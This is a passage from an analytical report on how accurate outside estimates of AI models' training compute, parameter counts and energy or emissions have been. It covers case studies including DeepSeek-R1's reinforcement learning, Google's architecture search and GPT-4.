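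The real effect is probably smaller, because models of the same size aren't all trained with the same compute. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, so part of the gain comes from extra compute. But Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that newer models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outscore older ones with equal compute, so it is fairly clear that the method overestimates compute for newer models. Epoch AI did not apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others it had estimated this way, and its true compute would probably be lower than an estimate from its scores.

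Training compute may not be the best single predictor of what a model can do. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares training compute with the length of the tasks that models can complete. In its fit, compute explained 73% of the variation in task length, but release date was more closely correlated with task length. An analyst who infers compute from capability may therefore be partly inferring how recent the model is.

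Distillation causes errors in the same direction. A smaller model that learns from a larger one can inherit some of its ability, which "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run" (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and early versions scored 41% and 45% respectively on GPQA Diamond. Estimating Flash's training compute from its benchmark score would include some of the compute used to train Pro. That would be a mistake for a regulator applying the EU's rules, which let developers leave out the parent model's training.

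A reasoning model's benchmark score also depends on how much computation it uses while answering, so two models with identical training compute can score differently. Epoch AI therefore gives no numerical estimate for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also gives none for the video generators Sora and Veo 2, which have no standard benchmarks. It judged that both were probably above 10^25 FLOP because users preferred their output to that of Meta Movie Gen, a model slightly below that level, and because both developers had ample hardware.

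Newer reference models would help account for algorithmic progress, but the developers of the strongest models rarely disclose enough for their models to serve as references. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, found compute figures for all 35 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in its sample, but for only 8 of the 27 closed models. Estimates fitted to models with known compute therefore rely mostly on open models, which may be less efficient than closed ones.

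Because models differ in how efficiently they use compute, one option is to estimate a lower bound. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) predict what a given compute budget can achieve by fitting a sigmoid to the upper edge of the scores at each level of pretraining compute, instead of to the average. Used in reverse, their curve would show roughly the least compute a well-trained model would need to reach a given score. This would be less informative than a central estimate, but less likely to put an efficient model above a legal threshold by mistake.

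### Circularity

Researchers often want to know how scores depend on compute, but estimates inferred from scores would mislead them. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, estimates how much compute the reference models would have needed to match GPT-4o's scores. Plotting those scores against that figure therefore gives a point close to the reference models' curve, however much compute OpenAI used. Adding many such points would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. It would also hide progress in efficiency, because the estimate assumes that GPT-4o is about as efficient as the reference models.

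Epoch AI tells users to exclude benchmark-based compute estimates from analyses of how compute relates to benchmark scores, and its database records the estimation method so that they can. It also excludes them from its own data on GPQA Diamond scores and compute, where the compute field is blank for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although all three have figures in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The risk of circularity is greater when someone copies a figure from that list without the note on how Epoch AI obtained it. Methods that predict benchmark scores from training compute, including some considered in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), need compute figures that weren't inferred from scores.

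Combining benchmarks into one index doesn't remove the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale without assuming any relationship between capability and compute. The index can therefore be safely compared with compute, but only if the compute figures are independent of the index.

### Inferring size from what a model remembers

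Two methods from 2026 test a model's memory instead of its reasoning, which avoids some of the problems caused by algorithmic progress. They estimate the model's parameter count, not its compute.

Li's method relies on the idea that a model can work out the answer to a math problem but has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened. Earlier research suggests that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed 89 faulty ones, and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Among models of the same size, it rose by only 0.13 points for each month later a model was released.

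When Li withheld one model at a time from the fit, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimates were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The worst estimate, for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, was seven times too high. As in Epoch AI's test, the fit usually still included other models from the same developer.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the premise in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 models from four families, model size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Within single families, they explained 74–94%. Families evidently differ in how much they recall at a given size, and an outsider can't correct for this when a closed model's family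 has no members of known size.

Refusals are another source of error. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at one of the harder levels, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Taken literally, that score gap would make Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals and treats estimates for such models as lower bounds.

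*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) raises the most serious doubts about the method. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of Li's analysis, which had estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. They found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not consider reliable either. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and later published a revised version, which is the source of the results above. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

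The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell by half between the first version and the revision, but the median error factor on the held-out test barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.48. In his reply, Li also listed results for different scoring rules. Two rules that fitted the open models about equally well (explaining 92% and 88% of the variation) gave estimates of 8.3 and 3.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Only a few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the estimate depends heavily on how the curve continues beyond them. A method that passes a test on known models can still give very uncertain estimates for the larger models that people most want to estimate.

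*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorized famous texts. Nikolić gives the model short fragments from 37 works, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and measures how often it correctly predicts the next word. In a held-out test on 19 dense models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size.

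The estimates were much less accurate for 16 mixture-of-experts models, which Nikolić had left out of the fit. Seven of the 16 published estimates were within a factor of two of the model's true total size, and 12 were within a factor of three. All but one were too low, the worst by a factor of five. Nikolić had expected the method to underestimate such models and claimed only lower bounds for them. Those bounds held for all 16 models, but most were well below the true size.

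The two methods can also give very different estimates for the same closed model. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion parameters and Li's gives 2.2 trillion, 18 times as many. Nikolić formally claims only a lower bound of 111 billion, which is compatible with both estimates.

Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to estimate training compute. Li found that memory tracks a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters better than its active ones, but compute depends on the active ones. The total is about 9 times the active count in the largest of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models that Nikolić tested and 31 times in Trinity Large, so an analyst who guessed a ratio in the middle could be off by a factor of nearly two. The analyst would also have to guess the number of training tokens, which differed by a factor of 7.5 between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

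## Estimates published before the developer's own figure

Estimates published before the developer's own figure are the most demanding test of accuracy, but very few are known. The best documented one covers a single stage of a model's training. Another covers a search for a better model design, which the usual definition of training compute excludes. These cases clearly show how outsiders go wrong when they have to guess an input, but there are too few to show how often this happens.

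### Llama 3.1 405B

When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it announced that it was still training one with more than 400 billion parameters. It also gave the size of its training data, about 15 trillion tokens. That was enough to apply the usual formula:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper, published in July, gave 3.8 × 10^25, so this calculation was off by a factor of 1.06. An analyst had to guess only whether Meta would train the largest model on about as much text as the smaller ones, which it did.

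The notes in Epoch AI's database entry for the model begin with "Stated in paper", so Epoch AI wrote them after Meta's disclosure, and the entry does not count as an earlier estimate. A calculation published between April and July 2024 would count, but even an exact match with Meta's figure would show little more than that Meta kept to its plan and the analyst multiplied correctly.

### DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning

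DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It had made the model by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, whose size and pretraining it had already documented. Graphs in the R1 paper let readers estimate the number of training steps and the length of the model's answers, but the paper did not give the number of answers per step or the chip-hours.

The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an article that followed soon after the release. DeepSeek had first produced an intermediate model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone, and then trained R1 itself in several more stages. Epoch AI calculated the compute for R1-Zero as follows:

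compute ≈ steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The 8 replaces the usual 6 because DeepSeek-V3 has an unusually expensive form of attention, which adds about 2 FLOP per active parameter for answers of the length in question. With Epoch AI's inputs, the formula gives:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10^9) × 8 = 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI published a figure of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which presumably reflects rounding. It converted this to about $1 million, assuming that the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining and that an H800 cost $2 an hour. It used the same $1 million as its estimate for all the training between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The later stages might have doubled the cost, but the number of questions per step might also have been half what Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI considered its estimate about equally likely to be too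 high or too low.

DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours in September 2025, in the supplement to a paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI had used, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. Epoch AI's $1 million was 3.4 times the cost of the whole process. For R1-Zero alone, its estimate implies about 490,000 chip-hours, 4.9 times the disclosed number.

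The error in FLOP is harder to determine because DeepSeek did not report its utilization. The table converts R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours to FLOP at several utilization values, using the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

| Utilization | Compute for R1-Zero (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 × 10^22 | 34 times |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^22 | 17 times |
| 20% | 7.2 × 10^22 | 8.5 times |
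| 33% (as in V3's pretraining) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.1 times |
| 100% | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.7 times |

A later Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumes 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning. The model spends much of this stage generating answers, which chips do less efficiently than processing existing text. At 5–20% utilization, the estimate is too high by a factor of 8.5 to 34. It would be too high even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed throughout. At the 8-bit peak, which is twice as fast, they would have needed 85% utilization to perform 6.1 × 10^23 operations, and large runs achieve far less than that.

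DeepSeek also published the missing settings in a revised version of its original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. Epoch AI had assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 8,000, so R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in total. Epoch AI's assumptions imply 524 million, about 98 times as many.

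Epoch AI had taken both numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them its biggest source of uncertainty, but the only alternative it discussed would have halved the estimate. Epoch AI may have misread the term "batch size". DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's 512 answers as a batch size of 512, so it counts answers there rather than questions. If the batch size of 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work also counted answers, Epoch AI did not need to multiply it by 64. That would explain a factor of 64, and R1-Zero's smaller batch would explain the remaining factor of two.

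With the disclosed settings, the formula gives a much lower figure than most of those in the table. The remaining unknown is the average answer length, which DeepSeek shows only in a graph. If Epoch AI's reading of 4,000 tokens was right, R1-Zero took 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP and the error factor is 97. If the average was 10,000 tokens, it took at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP and the error factor is at most 39.

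Those counts imply that the chips ran at only about 2–4% of their 16-bit peak, which is very low but plausible. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so there were 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that. DeepSeek was serving R1 to users at 50 tokens per second, and at that speed an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. Many chips may have spent much of each round waiting for the longest answers. I estimate that the true error factor in FLOP is above ten, though DeepSeek didn't disclose enough to confirm this.

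Epoch AI's estimate of chip-hours was closer than its estimate of FLOP because two errors partly canceled. Epoch AI assumed far too many answers, but it also assumed that the chips would run much faster than they did.

Epoch AI had run two sanity checks, and neither caught the error. The first found that generating 2 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's customer prices would have cost $2.2 million, or $600,000 with a discount, roughly in line with the estimate. But the 2 trillion tokens came from the same assumed number of answers as the estimate, so the check would have passed for almost any number. The second found that generating the tokens at 50 per second would take 7 to 8 days, close to the 198 hours, or just over 8 days, that R1-Zero's training took. But Epoch AI was assuming the 2,048-chip cluster that DeepSeek used for V3, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips.

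The error has little effect on the estimate of R1's total training compute. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning gives 3.9 × 10^24, which is at most 1.2 times the true total. The same error would distort an estimate much more for a model whose developer spent half of the compute on reinforcement learning.

The disclosure also casts doubt on the estimate by Erben and colleagues that about 20% of R1's compute went to the stages after pretraining. The 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek reported are about 5% of the 2.9 million that V3 and R1 took together. Their share of the FLOP is probably lower still, because the chips worked so slowly during reinforcement learning.

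Anyone scoring estimates of R1 has to check which training stages each figure covers. Çelebi (2025), in *DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for $294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs*, reported the new $294,000 figure as the cost of training R1, but it excludes the base model, which took another 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at the same price per chip-hour. An accurate estimate of R1's full training cost would therefore look 20 times too high next to $294,000.

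### Google's architecture search

The largest known error concerns a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate models and keeps the designs that work best. In early 2019, Google researchers published a search that had found an improved version of the Transformer. They reported that the search took 979 million training steps on Google's own TPU v2 chips, and that their base model took 10 hours for 300,000 steps on one such chip. The paper contained all the information needed for a good estimate, but it was scattered over several sections.

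In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (June 2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the energy use and emissions of several language models and of this search. The power draw of a TPU wasn't public, so they calculated how long the search would have taken on Nvidia P100 chips. The large version of the original Transformer had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s. At that speed, the search's 979 million steps would have taken 274,120 hours on eight chips, or 2.2 million chip-hours. They multiplied this by the power draw, the overhead of an average data center and the average emissions of US electricity, and got 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, or 284 metric tons.

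In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Their group included everyone who had written the search paper. The search had trained small stand-ins instead of full-size models. These were based on the smaller version of the Transformer, which runs each step 2.3 times faster, and they processed an eighth as much text per step. The search would therefore have taken about 117,000 chip-hours on P100s, which made the estimate 18.7 times too high.

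Patterson and colleagues also calculated that the search, as Google ran it, emitted 3.2 metric tons. The outside estimate was 88 times as high. The next table separates the causes of the difference.

| Difference between the estimate and the actual search | Factor | Affects compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2.33 | yes |
| Less text per step | 8.00 | yes |
| TPU v2 chips, which do more work per unit of energy | 3.28 | no |
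| Data center with less overhead | 1.44 | no |
| Emissions per unit of electricity | 1.00 | no |
| All combined | 88 | |

Only the factor of 18.7 is an error in the amount of computation, and strictly it is a ratio of chip-hours. The large Transformer has 3.3 times as many parameters as the small one, not 2.3 times, so the error in operations would be a factor of about 26. The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from the hardware and the data center. Calling this factor a mistake is a little unfair, because Strubell and colleagues explicitly based their figure on P100s in an average data center. But citing their figure as Google's emissions is an error.

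The 2019 paper also contained an almost exact estimate for the chips that Google had used. In the same table as the P100 figure, Strubell and colleagues listed the search at 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, calculated from the time that Google had reported for its base model. Patterson and colleagues later gave 32,633 hours. The error came from converting the estimate to a different chip.

Comparing the two rows would have suggested an error. If both were right, one TPU v2 would have done the work of 67 P100s, but by Patterson and colleagues' figures it did the work of 3.6. This kind of check would have been more useful than the price check on R1, because the two rows rested on different assumptions about the model.

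The case is weaker evidence about estimates of training compute than its fame suggests, because the usual definition counts the search as research and not as part of the run that produced a model. Patterson and colleagues complain that the popular press took the figure to describe training one model, when developers typically run such a search once and reuse the design many times. A fair tally should therefore list the 18.7 separately from errors on released models.

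It is still a useful example of how large errors happen. As with R1-Zero, the estimators used a sound formula and got most of the inputs right. They took one missing setting from a related piece of work, and that value was wrong by more than a factor of ten.

### Errors in energy and emissions

Estimates of a training run's energy use and emissions can be badly wrong even when the compute estimate is exactly right, yet writers often quote them as measures of the run's scale.

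In 2020, OpenAI reported that it trained GPT-3 on V100 chips using 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. In July of that year, *Carbontracker* (Anthony et al., 2020) used this information to estimate the training energy at 189 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the emissions at up to 85 metric tons. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues reported 1,287 MWh and 552 metric tons, based on measurements that OpenAI had shared with them, which means the *Carbontracker* energy estimate was 6.8 times too low.

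Nearly all of the error came from utilization. Anthony and colleagues assumed that each chip ran at its peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s, while OpenAI had measured 24.6 trillion. This made the estimated training time 5.3 times too short. They also assumed about 250 watts per chip, when OpenAI had measured 330. An analyst who made the same assumption about speed and multiplied it by GPT-3's true chip-hours would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of about five.

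GPT-3's utilization was low but not extraordinary. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) compared chip-hours with training compute for models in Epoch AI's database that had both. The comparison implied that chips ran at a nearly constant 27% of peak speed, and they use that percentage to fill in missing chip-hours.

Emissions depend on the local electricity supply as well. In the architecture search, this made no difference, because electricity at Google's data center in Georgia was about as carbon-intensive as the US average. It made a large difference for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters whose developers trained it on a French public supercomputer. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. The developers' paper, *BLOOM* (2022), compares the model with OPT, a model of almost the same size from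 Meta:

| Model | Energy | Emissions per kilowatt-hour | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 433 MWh | 57 grams | 25 metric tons |
| OPT | 324 MWh | 231 grams | 70 metric tons |

Training BLOOM took a third more energy than training OPT but caused about a third of the emissions, so ranking the two runs by emissions would put them in the wrong order for energy use.

Meta's paper on its first Llama models, *LLaMA* (2023), shows how much the choice of electricity supply can change an emissions figure. To compare models as if they had all been trained in the same place, Meta applied the US average carbon intensity of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour to every model, including BLOOM. This is 6.8 times the value for France, where BLOOM was trained, and it raises Meta's figure for BLOOM from 27 metric tons to about 182. Meta explained this choice, so the larger figure is not an error, but it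 would be wrong to cite it as BLOOM's actual footprint.

Working backward from emissions to energy is just as risky. An analyst who knew only that BLOOM had caused 25 metric tons of emissions, and who assumed the average carbon intensity of US electricity, would infer 65 MWh. This is about a seventh of the true energy, and any compute estimate based on it would be too low by the same factor.

Other, smaller inconsistencies arise because only some figures include cooling and other overhead. The developers' own comparison lists BLOOM's emissions as 25 metric tons, while *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) multiplies by 1.2 to account for overhead and gives 30. GPT-3's emissions appear as both 502 and 552 metric tons for the same reason.

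Emissions estimates are much better when they use the right hardware, training time and approximate location. Patterson and colleagues tried two public emissions calculators on training runs for which they had records. One was off by a factor of 1.9 at most and the other by a factor of 2.4. The two ways of calculating compute agree about as closely on documented runs.

### Looking for more cases in old copies of the database

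Epoch AI revises its database entries when better information appears, so once a developer discloses a figure, the current database is likely to show that figure instead of Epoch AI's earlier estimate. The entry for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not show what Epoch AI had estimated before July 2024, or whether it had an estimate at all. Old copies of the database preserve such estimates, and each estimate must have been made by the date of the copy it appears in.

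Finding a dated estimate this way means picking out the entries in an old copy for which Epoch AI had to guess an input, then looking for something the developer published later. A technical paper is the best source. Released weights reveal a model's size but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. The estimate and the developer's figure must also refer to the same version of the model.

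The database should have plenty of entries to test. Morand and colleagues used a copy with 897 models, 451 of which had a training compute figure. Epoch AI had labeled 77 of those entries Likely and 51 Speculative. If developers later disclosed the true value for just one in ten of these 128 models, that would add about 13 test cases, far more than the handful known today.

Two of Epoch AI's published tables give a small preview. The older one lists benchmark scores with notes on how Epoch AI obtained each compute figure, and the newer one is its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4 340B have the same compute in both, so comparing the two tables reveals no revision after a disclosure. (Some models have a figure only in the newer table, but that doesn't date the estimate, because the older one omits figures inferred from benchmarks.)

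GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is the most interesting candidate. Zhipu AI had said that it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but had not given their size. Epoch AI's notes take a figure of 200 billion parameters from another website, which cited no source for it. Epoch AI found the number plausible and calculated:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

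GLM-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if it has more than 167 billion active parameters. A guess at the parameter count that was 20% too high would be enough to wrongly place the model above the threshold.

In the older table, Epoch AI marked the estimate as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The newer table gives the same figure, 1.2 × 10^25, but labels it "High-precision", a better label than GPT-4 gets. The newer entry is for a different version of GLM-4, so Epoch AI may have had other evidence, but the entry's stated basis is still the parameter count and dataset size. The newer table does not show that the parameter count started as an unsourced guess.

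Several other entries could become test cases:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | guessed size, reported tokens | active parameters |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | reported cost | chip-hours, or size and tokens |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | size and tokens | ByteDance's own total |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 3.0 × 10^25 | training time, hardware and public statements | size and tokens |
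| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | size and tokens, while still in training | final token count |

None of these entries includes a later figure from the developer, so none has an error factor. The developers may have since published figures that the tables don't include. The estimates remain untested, and the fact that they still appear in later copies of the database is not evidence that they are right.

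Financial disclosures set only a loose upper limit on the cost of training any one model. MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have reported their spending on computing for research and development, and Epoch AI found that the estimated cost of their final training runs made up only a minority of those totals. Z.ai's disclosure doesn't help with GLM-4 in any case, because Epoch AI matched the reported spending to models released from the last quarter of 2024 onward, and GLM-4 came out before that.

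## GPT-4: many estimates and no confirmed figure

The usual figure for GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Several sources give nearly the same number, but they may not be independent, because most of them could have got it from a single SemiAnalysis article based on information from unnamed people.

### What OpenAI published with the model

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* alongside the model in March 2023. The report omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, with OpenAI citing competition and safety as its reasons. Some graphs in the report plot training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI scaled that axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. The graphs therefore show what fraction of GPT-4's compute a smaller model used, but not the absolute amount for either.

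The graphs illustrate how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance in advance. For one of them, it trained models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and measured their loss (their average error in predicting the next token) on its own computer code. It then fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The curve cannot reveal GPT-4's compute. If G is GPT-4's compute and x is a model's compute as a fraction of it, then C = xG and the curve becomes:

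L = (aG^b)x^b + c

A reader can work out b, c and the product aG^b from the graph, but cannot separate a from G. GPT-4 could have taken ten times as much compute, with a different value of a, and the graph would look the same. To estimate G, an outsider has to get a from another source.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated GPT-4's size from its loss on code, using scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020 and assuming that code is about as hard to predict as ordinary text. It arrived at roughly 17 trillion parameters, which would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training such a model would take 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 130 times the figure most people now use. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so the low loss on code probably made the model look far bigger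 than it was. The same paper mentions that the largest training set reported until then had 1.4 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the number required.

### Estimates from chips and training time

After the release, a commenter on an online forum tried the hardware method, assuming 25,000 A100 chips that ran for 90 days at 50% utilization:

25,000 × (300 × 10^12) × 0.50 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

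The commenter rounded this to 3 × 10^25, but the inputs were weak. The chip count came from an investment bank's research note, apparently from Morgan Stanley. According to another forum user, the note said that OpenAI was using 25,000 chips to train GPT-5 and only implied that most of them had been used to train GPT-4.

The commenter had also inferred the 90 days. OpenAI had said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the commenter reasoned that GPT-3.5 had occupied the same machine until three or four months earlier. Someone replied that the gap was at least five months and more likely six. Six months of training would double the estimate.

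SemiAnalysis published a far more detailed account on July 10, 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, attribute it to "many sources". Only paying subscribers could read the figures, but a GitHub user posted a copy of the article the next day. It gives these inputs:

- about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, of which about 280 billion are active
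- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeated text each time
- about 25,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization

The copy puts the total at about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. SemiAnalysis repeated that total in a later article about clusters of 100,000 H100s, so at least that number was copied correctly.

Patel and Wong were surer of some details than others. They gave the total size as something they "believe", and wrote that they did not understand how OpenAI avoided long idle periods with the chip arrangement they had heard about. They also found little about the reinforcement learning, so their compute total probably covers only pretraining.

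A month later, *A Really Big Computer* by geohot (2023), the programmer George Hotz, gave 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same 25,000 chips and about 90 days. That total implies about 50% utilization, as in the forum calculation. The difference between 2.15 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore reflects a disagreement about utilization, not new information about the run.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Patel and Wong had reported both, so the close match between Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's figures may only mean that both organizations relied on the same account. Epoch AI's documentation assigns GPT-4 to the Speculative band, which means the true value could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

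The next table compares each figure with SemiAnalysis's 2.15 × 10^25. Because that figure is unconfirmed, the last column shows how far apart the estimates are, not their error factors.

| Date | Source | Figure (FLOP) | Basis | Ratio to 2.15 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* | 2.9 × 10^27, from its parameters and tokens | OpenAI's loss curve | 133 |
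| 2023, after release | Forum commenter | 3 × 10^25 | Bank's research note, guessed utilization | 1.4 |
| July 2023 | Patel and Wong | 2.15 × 10^25 | Unnamed sources | 1 |
| August 2023 | geohot | 3 × 10^25 | Same chips and days | 1.4 |
| In its 2025 list | Epoch AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports of hardware and time | 1.02 |

The estimate in the first row is much less plausible than the others, because 25,000 A100s running at full speed would need nearly 12 years to perform 2.9 × 10^27 operations.

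Writers often repeat the figure without its uncertainty. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses Epoch AI's estimate as a unit for measuring data centers. He expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the number would be about 112. The Decoder reported a more cautious estimate from Epoch AI researchers, who put the requirement between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP when simulating whether 2012 hardware could have trained GPT-4.

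Forecasts made before GPT-4's release would be worth comparing because they could not have been copied from the July leak. SemiAnalysis wrote about GPT-4's design in January 2023, but it estimated the cost of training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, which it said would take 100,000 A100s about three months. At 40% utilization, that comes to 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.5 times the later consensus. This shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast, because the article presented such models as a barrier that GPT-4 would get past. A real forecast of GPT-4's compute could be scored only against the consensus, which would show whether the forecaster agreed with later estimators but not whether any of them were right.

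### The leaked inputs, worked both ways

SemiAnalysis's inputs are complete enough to apply both methods. Counting operations gives:

6 × (280 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method uses the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The result depends on which end of each reported range one uses:

| Training time | At 32% utilization (FLOP) | At 36% utilization (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
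| 90 days | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 100 days | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

All four results are within a factor of 1.13 of the operation count. The reported parameter counts are also consistent. SemiAnalysis describes 16 experts (the interchangeable parts of a mixture-of-experts model) with about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. Two experts process each token, so the model has 277 billion active parameters and 1.83 trillion in total.

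SemiAnalysis made two small slips that don't change the compute estimate. It says generating one token takes about 560 trillion FLOP, but 2 FLOP for each of 280 billion parameters is 560 billion. Its training cost estimate of $63 million at $1 per chip-hour implies 63 million chip-hours, but 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days come to only 54–60 million.

The two methods may agree partly because one uses a result from the other. At full speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.74 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Dividing the operation count by this gives a utilization of 32.4%, and the same calculation for 90 days gives 36.0%. Those are the two ends of SemiAnalysis's range, so someone may have calculated the utilization from the parameters and tokens instead of learning it from a source, in which case the two methods had to agree.

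SemiAnalysis's later article also suggests that the total wasn't calculated from the hardware. It gives about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000 but keeps the total at 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the training time at 90 to 100 days. If the total had been calculated from the hardware, a fifth fewer chips should have lowered it by a fifth. Keeping it fixed raises the implied utilization to 40–44%.

The remaining part of the test is whether the implied utilization is plausible. At 32–36%, it falls within the usual range of 30–50%, but many other totals would also pass. With 25,000 chips, any total from about 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP implies a utilization in that range for some training time between 90 and 100 days. If OpenAI actually used 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the utilization 50–55%, which is high but possible. With 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.7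 × 10^25 FLOP and the utilization 25–28%, close to what OpenAI got when training GPT-3.

The check also assumes that the chip count and the training time are right. They came from the same article as the parameter and token counts, and possibly from the same people. The figures could also be consistent if an informant had described an earlier version of the model or an abandoned training run. Consistency makes some mistakes unlikely, such as a misplaced zero in the token count, but it doesn't show that the figures describe the model OpenAI released.

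### Apparent confirmations

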